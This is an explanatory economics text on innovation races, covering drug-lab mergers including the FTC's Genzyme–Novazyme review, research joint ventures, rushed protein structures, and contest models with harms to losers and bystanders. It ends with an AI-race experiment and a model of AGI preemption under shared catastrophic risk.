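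Nelson, Gurrea and colleagues (2002), in *The Economics of Innovation*, a survey for the American Bar Association, call this problem "over fishing" and note that it is less likely in industries where firms can pursue many different ideas. A crowded race does not mean that a country does too much research overall. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, review estimates that allow for racing and for sales taken from rivals, and these still put society's return on research far above the return to the firms that pay for it.

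Free entry also makes industry statistics hard to interpret. In a second 1980 paper, Dasgupta and Stiglitz modelled firms that spend on research to lower their costs and keep entering until profits disappear. Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, restate the result in two equations:

1/n = E·R and R/(1 − R) = α.

Suppose an industry's firms are all equal and the price elasticity of demand is 1.25. If a firm's unit cost falls by 0.11 percent when it does 1 percent more research, the industry ends up with eight firms that spend 10 percent of revenue on research. If unit cost falls by 0.25 percent instead, the industry ends up with four firms that spend 20 percent. The industry with fewer firms spends a larger share of its revenue on research, but not because it has fewer firms. Better technical opportunities caused both differences, and merging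 the eight firms into four would not create those opportunities.

Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) describes a related result by John Sutton. When firms must sink large sums before they can sell anything, only a few can earn enough to recover them, so the industry cannot have many firms for long. Gilbert adds that the minimum level of concentration this implies may be low, so a merger could still make a difference.

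### When two racers merge

When two labs merge, their common owner no longer spends money to move the patent from one lab to the other, and can close a lab that repeats the other's work. The owner also has less reason to hurry. The table applies this to two of the drug races from Loury's model. In both, the patent is worth $10 million and the drug is worth $30 million to society as a whole, including the winner. Research costs about 110 times as much in the slow race as in the other.

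| Effect of the merger | Fast race | Slow race |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the drug | 0.45 → 1.07 years | 5.0 → 6.8 years |
| The two labs' joint payoff | +$1.5m | +$0.3m |
| Everyone else's payoff | −$1.1m | −$1.4m |
| Total | +$0.4m | −$1.1m |

The labs gain from merging in both races, so their wish to merge does not show whether society would gain.

These figures assume that only one drug ever reaches the market. If both labs would have succeeded with different drugs, a merger also raises prices. In the ferry example, two competing operators would charge $46.67 and a single owner $60, and the higher price costs passengers $622 a season. Faster progress can make up for such losses. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if costs fall by 1 percent a year, the savings offset a 5 percent loss from higher prices within five years.

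Economists disagree about whether a merger usually slows research. Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti, then economists at the European Commission, argued in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (2017) that it does. Suppose two labs each get one attempt at a $10 million patent, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both succeed. A lab pays $10x² million for a success chance of x. Two rivals each choose a 40 percent chance, so at least one succeeds 64 percent of the time. A common owner gains nothing from a second success, so it chooses 33 percent for each lab, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 56 percent. In the paper's fuller model, firms outside the merger do more research in response, but overall innovation still tends to fall.

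Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo replied in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (2018) that the merged firm may prefer to put all its money into one lab. Suppose a 40 percent chance of finding a drug costs $2 million and an 80 percent chance costs $5.4 million. Two rivals each choose the smaller programme, because a rival that also succeeded would take the patent half of the time, which makes the extra spending unprofitable. A common owner closes one lab and runs the larger programme in the other, raising the chance of getting the drug from 64 to 80 percent. The disagreement is therefore over whether extra research money is better spent in a second lab or in the first, which varies by project.

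### Genzyme and Novazyme

People with Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder, lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a form of stored sugar. Glycogen builds up and destroys their muscles, and the disease often kills infants and young children. No effective treatment existed in September 2001, when the biotechnology company Genzyme bought another, Novazyme, for about $120 million. Genzyme had 5,200 employees and sales of almost $1 billion a year. Novazyme was two years old, with about 80 employees and no products on the market.

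Both companies were developing a replacement enzyme, and neither had tested its own in people. Genzyme had also backed enzymes from two partners, but neither of those could be made on a commercial scale. Under the Orphan Drug Act, an American law that encourages treatments for rare diseases, the first company to win approval would have the market to itself for seven years, unless a later drug proved superior.

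The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law, investigated the purchase after it was completed. It closed the case on January 13, 2004, by a vote of three to one, with one commissioner not voting. The commissioners argued about the case in public. Wald and Feinstein (2004), in *Merger Enforcement in Innovation Markets*, note that the FTC's earlier challenges to drug mergers on these grounds had all ended in settlements, with little explanation of the economic reasoning.

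In *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris*, Muris (2004) saw no race between Genzyme and Novazyme that their merger could end. He argued that two firms are racing to market only if at least one believes that changing its research budget would significantly change its chance of arriving first, and he found no evidence that either company believed this. Novazyme hoped to make a better enzyme, not to finish first, and Genzyme wanted to start selling as soon as possible whatever Novazyme did.

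Muris took the danger to a second drug more seriously. If Genzyme's own enzyme succeeded, a better one from Novazyme would take sales from it. Genzyme might hold the second drug back until the first one's seven years of protection ended, and so get fourteen years in all. But a better enzyme would also attract more patients, and Novazyme's methods might help Genzyme treat related diseases. The terms of the purchase also suggested that Genzyme did not plan a delay. It had promised Novazyme's former shareholders $87.5 million if two products won approval by set dates. It had also put John Crowley, Novazyme's chief executive, in charge of its Pompe research, and two of Crowley's children had the disease.

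Muris put the chance that Genzyme's own enzyme would fail at about 25 percent. In that case the merger would help patients, because it had probably sped up Novazyme's work. If the enzyme worked, the merger could only delay a second drug, a danger he called "a bare theoretical possibility". He did not estimate the size of the benefit or the harm. At his odds, patients gain on balance if the benefit in the first case is more than three times the expected harm in the second. That is plausible for a fatal disease, because a first treatment matters more than an improved one. But the calculation assumes that losing its only rival did not slow Genzyme's own programme.

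Thompson (2004), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, rejected that assumption. The merger had united the only two companies in the world working on such enzymes. Before it, Genzyme had reason to finish first, and with as long a lead as possible in case Novazyme produced something better. Thompson also read the terms of the purchase differently, noting that Genzyme could save the $87.5 million by being late and that Crowley had left after about a year. Novazyme had expected to begin human trials by the end of 2001, but Genzyme later forecast a launch between 2009 and 2011. Muris blamed optimistic early forecasts and unexpected technical problems.

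Thompson conceded that the evidence could not show whether the merger had slowed the research, since nobody could observe how fast an independent Novazyme would have gone. The choice therefore depended on who bore the burden of proof. Thompson wanted the law to presume harm when a merger leaves only one company doing the research, unless the company could show otherwise. Muris replied that neither theory nor evidence supported this presumption, and that it would block mergers that speed up research. Harbour joined the FTC too late to vote, but in *Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* she sided with Thompson on the presumption and compared parallel research programmes to American states trying out different laws. In its closing letter, the FTC (2004) said that closing the case was not a finding that the merger had been lawful.

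Genzyme's own enzyme, Myozyme, won American approval in April 2006 and was the first treatment approved for Pompe disease (Genzyme, 2006). The second approved drug came only in August 2021 and from the same business, by then part of Sanofi, according to the Muscular Dystrophy Association's *FDA Approves Sanofi Genzyme’s Nexviazyme for Treatment of Pompe Disease* (2021). BioWorld's *Sanofi’s long-term ERT for Pompe disease gets FDA nod* reports that Sanofi planned to charge the same price for it as for the older drug. Amicus Therapeutics, a competitor that Crowley had gone on to lead, won American approval in 2023.

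The roughly seventeen years with a single supplier match what Thompson feared, but the same could have happened without the merger, because Novazyme's enzyme was at an early stage in 2001 and most drugs at that stage fail. The quick approval of the first drug likewise fits Muris's account without proving it, since Genzyme might have finished sooner with a rival.

### Sharing research without merging

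Thompson suggested that Genzyme and Novazyme could have formed a narrow research venture and stayed competitors. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had made such ventures legally safer. Under the Act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Partners who notify the authorities are liable only for actual damages, not the usual triple damages. Supporters of the Act argued that American companies were wasting money on duplicate research while their Japanese competitors cooperated.

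Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) showed that the effect of cooperation depends on *spillovers*, the part of a firm's research that benefits its rivals without payment. In their model, two firms choose how much research to do to lower their costs and then compete for customers. Suppose two ferry companies face the usual demand for tickets and a cost of $20 per passenger. Each can spend 4x² dollars to lower its own cost per passenger by x dollars. The table compares what happens when the companies choose their research separately and when they choose it together to maximise their joint profit. In both cases they compete on ticket sales.

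| Share of the saving that the rival also gets | Cost cut from each company's research: separate | Cost cut from each company's research: joint | Fare: separate | Fare: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.71 | $2.29 | $43.53 | $45.14 |
| Half | $3.56 | $3.56 | $43.11 | $43.11 |
| All | $2.35 | $5.00 | $43.53 | $40.00 |

When none of the research spills over, each company's research takes customers from the other, so the partners agree to do less and fares rise. When all of it spills over, each company would rather the other paid for it, and cooperation overcomes this. Doraszelski's condition for patent races works in a similar way.

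The model assumes that cooperation leaves the spillover unchanged, but partners in a joint venture usually share their results, which in effect moves them from the first row of the table to the last. Even if nothing would otherwise have leaked, partners who share everything cut costs by more and charge $40.00 instead of $43.53. The fare falls only if they still compete for passengers. If they also set fares together, they do slightly more research but charge $54.29. The 1984 Act accordingly protects joint research but not agreements on prices. It applies however much knowledge leaks between the partners, although in the model the amount of leakage determines whether the public gains.

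### Evidence on competition and innovation

In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some market power are better placed to innovate than small competitive ones. Kenneth Arrow countered in 1962, as Gilbert explains it, that a monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already earns. Suppose a new engine lowers the cost of carrying a ferry passenger from $20 to $10. A monopoly operator's profit would rise from $1,600 to $2,025, a gain of $425. If several ferries competed at a fare of $20, a company with a patent on the engine could charge just under $20, carry 80 passengers and earn almost $800.

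Arrow's example is about lowering costs, but Nelson and colleagues report that less than a quarter of American industrial research spending went to that. Gilbert reviewed the evidence and found modest support for the view that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods because they can apply the saving to more output. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps innovation and some evidence that competition does.

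Philippe Aghion and four co-authors proposed in 2005 that both sides could be right. They compared profit margins and patents in British industries from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Patenting followed an upside-down U, peaking at intermediate levels of competition. In their explanation, stiffer competition pushes evenly matched firms to innovate to escape it, but it discourages firms that have fallen behind, because it shrinks the profit they could earn by catching up.

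The inverted U has not held up well. Juan Correa re-examined the same data in 2012 and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States created a special court for patent appeals. More competition went with more patents before the break, but there was no clear relationship afterwards. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among American companies. Profit margins also depend on past innovation, which is the problem Dasgupta and Stiglitz identified. Aghion and his co-authors tried to get around it by using policy changes such as privatisations, which altered competition for reasons largely unrelated to research.

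Even a reliable curve would not settle a merger case, because a merger puts two research programmes under one owner as well as reducing competition for customers. In a 2021 study of drug development, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that drug projects were less likely to continue after an acquisition if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. The economists estimated that in 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions they studied, the buyer wanted to end a competing project. The rate could be much higher when a company buys its only rival, which is the case in which Thompson wanted the law to presume harm.

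## Whether racing makes rivals less careful

A company in a race chooses how to work as well as how much to spend. It can try a method that may turn out very fast or very slow, cut its tests short, or release a product before it is ready. These choices barely show in a research budget, and most of the models described so far leave them out, though the ferry example included one, the skipped hull inspection.

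### Gambling on a faster method

Economists took up these choices in the 1980s, starting with risk, meaning uncertainty about the result of research rather than danger to bystanders. Suppose two labs are racing for a drug patent worth $10 million, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The usual method takes exactly four years. A new method takes either three or five years, with equal chances. If the labs finish at the same moment, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. The drug is also worth $10 million to society, so whatever is best for the two labs together is best for society.

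| | Each lab expects ($m) | Both labs together ($m) | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the usual method | 3.35 | 6.70 | 4.0 |
| One tries the new method | 3.70 (new), 3.35 (usual) | 7.06 | 3.5 |
| Both try the new method | 3.54 | 7.07 | 3.5 |

Each lab wins half the time in every row. A lab that gambles against the usual method wins when the gamble takes three years and loses when it takes five, so all of its wins come early. Society gains too, because it needs the drug only once and gets it from whichever lab finishes first. But the second lab's gamble adds almost nothing overall. The average wait stays at 3.5 years, and $0.17 million of the $0.18 million the second lab gains comes out of the first lab's expected prize. If the new method cost an extra $0.1 million, both labs would still use it, although society would do better if only one did.

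Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, traced the excess risk-taking to the harm that one lab's gamble does to the other. In their example, a rival's product is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5. A lab can choose a project with the same range or one with a range from 3 to 6, which has the same average. A rival with a 5, its best result, always beats a lab that chose the narrow range but loses a third of the time to one that chose the wide range. With a 4, its worst result, its chance of winning rises from zero to one third. The lab's choice of the wide range therefore makes the rival win less often with good products and more often with poor ones, which harms the rival because the prize grows with quality.

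Racers take other gambles too seldom. Suppose labs can replace the usual method with a risky one that has a 10 percent chance of finding the drug after one year and otherwise never finds it. A lab whose rival uses the usual method expects $0.9 million from the risky method and $3.35 million from the usual one, so neither lab will try the risky method. Yet the two labs together would expect $6.94 million if one of them tried it, compared with $6.70 million if both used the usual method, because a second lab on the usual method only repeats the work of the first.

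Economists reached different conclusions partly because they assumed different kinds of gambles. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that racers may take too few risks. But de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, showed that if the possible dates of discovery are spread symmetrically around the average, as they are with the three-or-five-year method, racers never take less risk than is best for society and may take more. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between private and social risk depends on *skewness*, which describes whether the rare outcomes are very good or very bad. Dasgupta and Maskin's result also holds only if very good outcomes are reasonably common.

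Dasgupta and Maskin also found that racers choose methods that are too similar. Suppose each of two compounds has an even chance of becoming a $10 million drug. If both labs test the same compound, they succeed or fail together, and each expects $2.5 million. If one lab switches to the other compound, and the two compounds' chances of success are independent, each lab expects $3.75 million. The lab that switches gains $1.25 million, and so does its rival. If switching costs $2 million, neither lab will switch, although a switch would leave the two labs $0.5 million better off in total.

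Cutting corners is usually more like the three-or-five-year method than the long shot. It offers a good chance of finishing early but some chance of failure, and a racer who fails loses only a race it might have lost anyway.

### Releasing a result too early

A lab that already has a result must decide how long to improve it before publishing or patenting it. Suppose the value of the result grows at 50 percent a year at first, and this rate falls by 10 percentage points each year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a lab without rivals waits until growth has slowed to 10 percent, which takes four years. Now suppose a rival might release the same result first, at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and the loser gets nothing. The lab then discounts the future at 30 percent and releases its result after two years, when it is worth a third less than it would have been after four.

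Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, modeled a patent race in which no firm can see whether a rival has already made the breakthrough. They found that this fear of being beaten can make firms patent earlier than is best for society. Other forces encourage delay. A firm that holds back its patent ignores the money its rivals spend on the same search in the meantime. A firm that may leave the industry before the next race also has little reason to care about the inventions others could build on its disclosure.

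To estimate the size of the effect, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, with four competing firms. In the fitted model, the socially best research time for a new seed is 43 percent longer than the time firms take, and the seeds they patent are worth only 62 percent of what they could be. Weaker patents would raise welfare by 46 percent if they left room for only two firms, but by only 5 percent if all four remained, so most of the gain comes from having fewer racers. These figures depend on how fast a seed's value grows with further research. Nobody can observe that, so Hopenhayn and Squintani chose the growth rates that best reproduced the industry's research times and returns.

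They knew of no systematic measurements of the effect. A 2005 study of American patent records by Cohen and Ichii found that firms disclose their inventions sooner when they are racing, but earlier disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a worse invention. To show that racing makes the work worse, researchers need a field in which they can measure its quality.

### Rushed protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One score, the resolution, measures how fine a detail the experiment captured, and researchers cannot manipulate it. Scientists also report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces powerful X-rays. Matt Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that these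 dates make it possible to see which teams were competing on the same protein at the same time.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test a model of rushed science. They took its trade-off from a 2017 model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, in which an idea improves the longer a researcher develops it, but a rival may publish first. Hill and Stein added the decision to enter the race. Scientists invest more in starting a project that promises more acclaim, so the most promising projects attract the most rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the questions they consider most important.

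Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) explains why such projects can attract too many researchers. Suppose two researchers can each work on a $10 million problem or a $6 million problem. Each has a 50 percent chance of solving either problem, and if both work independently on the same one, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them solves it. Both choose the $10 million problem, because each can expect $3.75 million from sharing it and $3 million from working alone on the smaller one. Together they expect $7.5 million, but they would expect $8 million if they worked on different problems.

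Hill and Stein measured how promising a project was by predicting how often others would cite the structure, using facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of this measure with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 60 percent more likely to be part of a race, a difference of 4 percentage points. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure below about three quarters of the others.

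Promising proteins may have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work with. Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, but their estimates changed very little. They also looked at structural genomics groups, federally funded teams whose task is to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These teams care less about being first, and they publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the genomics groups' quality should fall as much on promising proteins as other scientists' does, but it fell less. This comparison could still mislead if difficulty and promise are more closely linked in university labs than in genomics groups.

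In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein described projects to scientists in several fields and randomly varied how much competition the scientists were led to expect. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because the projects were imagined, the answers are weaker evidence than the archive about what scientists do. But project difficulty cannot explain the difference in answers, since expected competition was varied at random.

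The rush did little lasting damage to knowledge, because later teams usually produced a better structure of the same protein. Doing so nearly always took an entirely new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on redoing rushed work. Allowing for more uncertainty about the cost of an experiment widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These figures cover only the cost of repeating work, and a full account would also include what other researchers gained from having a rough structure two months sooner.

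Losing such a race does less damage than losing a patent race. Hill and Stein (2025) found in a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that the beaten team is less likely to publish in a top journal and receives 21 percent fewer citations. The loser therefore keeps most of the credit, at least as measured by citations, but scientists still hurry.

### When a rejection loses the race

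A scientist who deposits a mediocre structure still gets credit for it, but a regulator can refuse to approve a badly tested drug. A rival can therefore make a drug company more careful.

Suppose proper testing takes a lab six months. A lab that skips it can apply for approval at once, but the regulator rejects 60 percent of such applications, and a rejected lab needs eight months to put things right. A lab without rivals would skip the tests, because its average delay is then 4.8 months instead of six. Now suppose two equal labs compete, and the first to win approval gets the whole market. Testing raises a lab's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent if its rival tests, and from 50 to 60 percent if its rival doesn't, so both labs test. Competition makes them more careful because the eight-month delay after a rejection can now lose a lab the market.

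This works only if the regulator is strict enough. If it rejected 30 percent of the untested drugs, both labs would skip the tests. With two equal labs, the rejection rate has to be above 50 percent. With five, each lab has only a 20 percent chance of winning if they all test, so the rate has to be above 80 percent.

The labs also have to be level for both to test. If one is a month behind, it is certain to lose when both test, so it prefers the 40 percent chance it gets by skipping the tests. The leader then does better by skipping them too, but if the leader skips, the follower does better by testing. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the follower skips the tests 79 percent of the time and the leader 53 percent, even though the regulator rejects 60 percent of untested drugs.

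A 2018 model by Chen, Pan and Zhang, which Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) summarise, has a similar threshold. In the model, firms divide their effort between a predictable line of research and an uncertain one. They put too little into the uncertain line if the patent office sets a high standard for granting patents, and too much if it sets a low one.

In all these cases, the failure shows up before anyone collects the prize, and it hurts the firm that took the risk. If the flaw appears only after the firm has won the market, or if the harm falls on someone else, having a rival gives the firm no extra reason to be careful.

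### Experiments on risk in races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) summarise laboratory experiments on how people in a contest choose between safe and risky options. People often take more risk when they have little chance of winning, when risk improves their rank and when the winner takes more of the reward. The results also vary with gender, earlier wins and losses, and the rules of the contest. Evidence from outside the laboratory is partly similar. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero reported in 2012 that weightlifters just behind the leaders attempted riskier lifts than either the leaders or those far behind.

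In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment using a game based on formal models of AI races. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more units of the game's currency than Safe, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew how long it would last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, or the two shared them if they were level.

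A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and expects about 99 units, even in the 90 percent version. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects only about 7 units in the 90 percent version. In the 10 percent version each expects about 61, so both do slightly better by racing than by playing safe.

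Players chose Unsafe often in every version. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses, which means that they put them on record before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. The data supported neither. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common only in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added after seeing how players behaved in the other two. (One caption in the paper gives this difference the other way round, but its regressions agree that the players at 10 percent took more risks.)

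People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 percent, which matters for the argument about drug approval. When Fernández Domingos and Han reduced the game to four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at 90 percent was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice. At 60 percent, players in equilibrium start with Unsafe. The larger threat to the prize should therefore have made people more careful.

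The claim in the paper's title rests on thin evidence from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. The p-value was 0.048, so if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 5 percent of the time. When the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice, the p-value is 0.113, which most researchers would not count as a finding. A simpler regression that doesn't separate the situations players were in gives a small effect in the opposite direction.

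The rival's last move seems to have mattered more. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe play than others, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

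The 338 people in the main analysis, 44 percent of them from South Africa, played for small stakes against a stranger. A company with engineers, lawyers and a reputation might choose differently. Every player had a rival and the prize was always 100 units, so the experiment lacks the comparison needed to tell whether people would have chosen Safe more often without a rival or with a smaller prize gap. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide how much danger to impose on others.

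## Contests whose winner harms losers and bystanders

Outside the laboratory, winning a race or rushing to win it often harms the losing rival, every company in the industry, or people who took no part in the race. How the harm affects competitors' effort depends on who suffers it and what causes it.

Suppose two chemical companies on the shore of the same lake compete for the patent on a new pesticide. The patent is worth $100 million, and Tullock's rule with m = 1 sets each company's chance of winning. If the pesticide harms nobody, each company spends $25 million and can expect a net gain of $25 million.

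### Harm to the loser

Now suppose the new pesticide makes the loser's existing product unsaleable. Let W be the winner's gain, L the loser's loss, p a company's chance of winning and x its spending. The company's expected payoff is

p·W − (1 − p)·L − x = p·(W + L) − L − x.

The separate −L on the right is the same whatever the company does, so it doesn't affect the company's choice. The rest is an ordinary contest for a prize of W + L, the prize gap. If W and L are both $100 million, each company spends a quarter of $200 million, or $50 million. Each is equally likely to gain or lose $100 million, so on average it loses the $50 million it spent. Neither company drops out, because a company that spent nothing would lose $100 million for certain.

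Both companies therefore race even though they correctly expect to lose money. With n equal rivals, each expects (W + L)/n² − L, which is negative when L exceeds W/(n² − 1). Two rivals race at a loss if losing costs more than a third of what winning brings. The threshold falls to an eighth for three rivals and a twenty-fourth for five. With W and L both at $100 million, five companies would spend a total of $160 million on a patent worth $100 million.

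The loss is larger in an all-pay auction, where the highest spender is certain to win. The two companies would spend an average of $100 million each and expect to lose $100 million each, as if each were sure to be beaten. Klose and Kovenock (2012) note in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* that every rival expects exactly the loser's payoff whenever all the prize gaps are equal.

If the winner simply takes over the loser's customers, L is part of W rather than a loss to society, and the waste is the money both companies spent.

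### Harm that comes whoever wins

Suppose instead that the loser keeps its old product, but making the new pesticide pollutes the lake that supplies both companies' water. This costs each company D, so a company's expected payoff is now p·W − D − x. Since D is the same for the winner and the loser, each company spends $25 million whether D is $1 million or $10 billion. If D is $100 million, each expects to lose $75 million by racing and $100 million by dropping out while the other races.

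D does not change how hard the companies race, because the lake is polluted whether a company wins or loses. It can determine whether they race at all, though, if both are able to leave the pesticide alone. If D is $60 million, a company whose rival holds back could make the pesticide itself and gain $40 million, so mutual restraint would not last. If D is $150 million, a sole maker would lose $50 million, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The race is an equilibrium too, because a company that expects its rival to go ahead loses $125 million by competing and $150 million by standing aside.

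### Harm that grows with speed

In the last case, the danger comes from haste. Each $1 million that a company spends on going faster raises the chance of a chemical spill by 0.1 percentage points, and a spill would cost each company $1 billion. Each $1 million spent on speed therefore also costs the company $1 million in expected damage to itself. This doubles the cost of speed, so each company spends half as much on it, $12.5 million instead of $25 million. If a spill would cost each company $2 billion, each would spend only $8.3 million.

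A larger disaster therefore slows this race, but by less than would be best for the two companies together. Each unit of speed also adds $1 million to the rival's expected damage, which is the hazard externality in Gan's model. As in any Tullock contest, the companies would jointly do best to spend nothing.

The table compares the cases, in millions of dollars, with W at 100.

| Harm | Each spends | Each expects from racing | Each expects from dropping out alone |
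|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | +25 | 0 |
| The loser loses 100 | 50 | −50 | −100 |
| Both lose 100, whoever wins | 25 | −75 | −100 |
| Speed raises the chance of a spill that costs each 1,000 | 12.5 | +12.5 | about 0 |

In the last row, dropping out costs nothing because a company without a rival has no reason to hurry, so the danger almost disappears.

### When it matters who wins

With more than two rivals, a loser may care which of the others wins. *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster, 1993) gives each rival a separate payoff for each possible winner. Tullock's contest is the special case in which a loser doesn't care which rival wins.

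Klose and Kovenock compare two of Linster's three-player examples with all-pay auctions. To illustrate one of the examples, we can imagine three companies proposing a standard plug for electric cars, where the company whose design wins gets $100 million. Ann's and Carl's companies have similar designs, so if one wins, the other still earns $50 million. Ben's design is incompatible with both, so they get nothing if he wins, and he gets nothing if either of them wins.

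Under Tullock's rule with m = 1, Ann and Carl spend $16.3 million each and Ben spends $24.5 million. Ben wins 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three designs were incompatible. Ann and Carl each spend less because each also gains if the other wins. A win by Ann or Carl produces $150 million for the three companies combined and a win by Ben only $100 million, but Ben is the most likely of the three to win.

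In the all-pay auction, there is an equilibrium in which Ann stays out while Ben and Carl spend $50 million each on average, and Ben wins half the time. Ben and Carl expect no profit, but Ann expects $25 million. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, had found that in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays, some bidders also do best by staying away, even though this does not protect them from the harm another buyer may do.

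*The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2015) finds that the usual outcome, in which only two rivals spend anything, still holds if the harms that depend on the winner's identity are small. Larger harms can overturn the standard results.

### Paying to keep a weapon from others

The seller of a dangerous good can profit from buyers' fear that a rival will get it. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) show how in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. Suppose three neighbouring countries would each value a weapon at $10 billion, and each would suffer $8 billion of harm if a neighbour had it. A country that expects a neighbour to get the weapon otherwise will pay up to $18 billion, which is the weapon's value plus the harm avoided.

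The seller can do better by selling to nobody. It offers all three countries a contract and announces that if one refuses, a neighbour will get the weapon. If all three sign, the seller destroys the weapon and each country pays slightly less than $8 billion. Signing is better for each country than refusing, so all three sign and the seller collects nearly $24 billion. Jehiel and his co-authors call the sum a buyer will pay its "worst fear". They assume that buyers "cannot 'escape to the moon'", so refusing to take part does not protect a country from the harm.

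If all three countries refused, they would keep their money and nobody would get the weapon. But under the contract, a country that signs alone gets the weapon for slightly less than it is worth to that country, so a pact to refuse would break down. The companies on the lake face the same problem when a sole maker would gain more from the patent than it would lose from the pollution.

Ukraine's nuclear weapons prompted the paper. After the breakup of the Soviet Union, Ukraine held 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received $350 million in American economic aid in 1994 and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. Russia also cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts. The deal fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because part of the money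 paid for the dismantling itself.

The seller's plan depends on knowing how dangerous each buyer would be. Buyers have no reason to reveal this, since the harm they would do to others doesn't affect what the weapon is worth to them. In an example with two buyers, each buyer has a value for the object and would do some amount of harm to the other by buying it, and both figures are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. If only the buyer knows its figures, the seller earns most by selling to the buyer with the higher value, provided that value is above $75 million. A buyer who values the object at $80 million could get it even if its purchase did $100 million of harm.

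### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the logic of preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two countries can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, which the leader keeps except for a share S that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π it ruins both countries, at a cost of D to each. The leader also pays a deployment cost I. The expected payoffs are

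leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)·π), a threshold that does not contain D.

Suppose π is 80 percent, I is $40 billion, D is $1,000 billion, V is $200 billion and the follower gets nothing. The leader then expects to lose $80 billion and the follower $200 billion. Each country would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D doubles, the leader expects to lose $280 billion and the follower $400 billion, so leading is still better by $120 billion.

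The table gives the value that AGI must exceed, in billions of dollars, for deployment to pass each test.

| Cost of ruin to each country | Leading beats following | Leading beats no deployment at all | The two countries gain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 300 | 550 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 550 | 1,050 |

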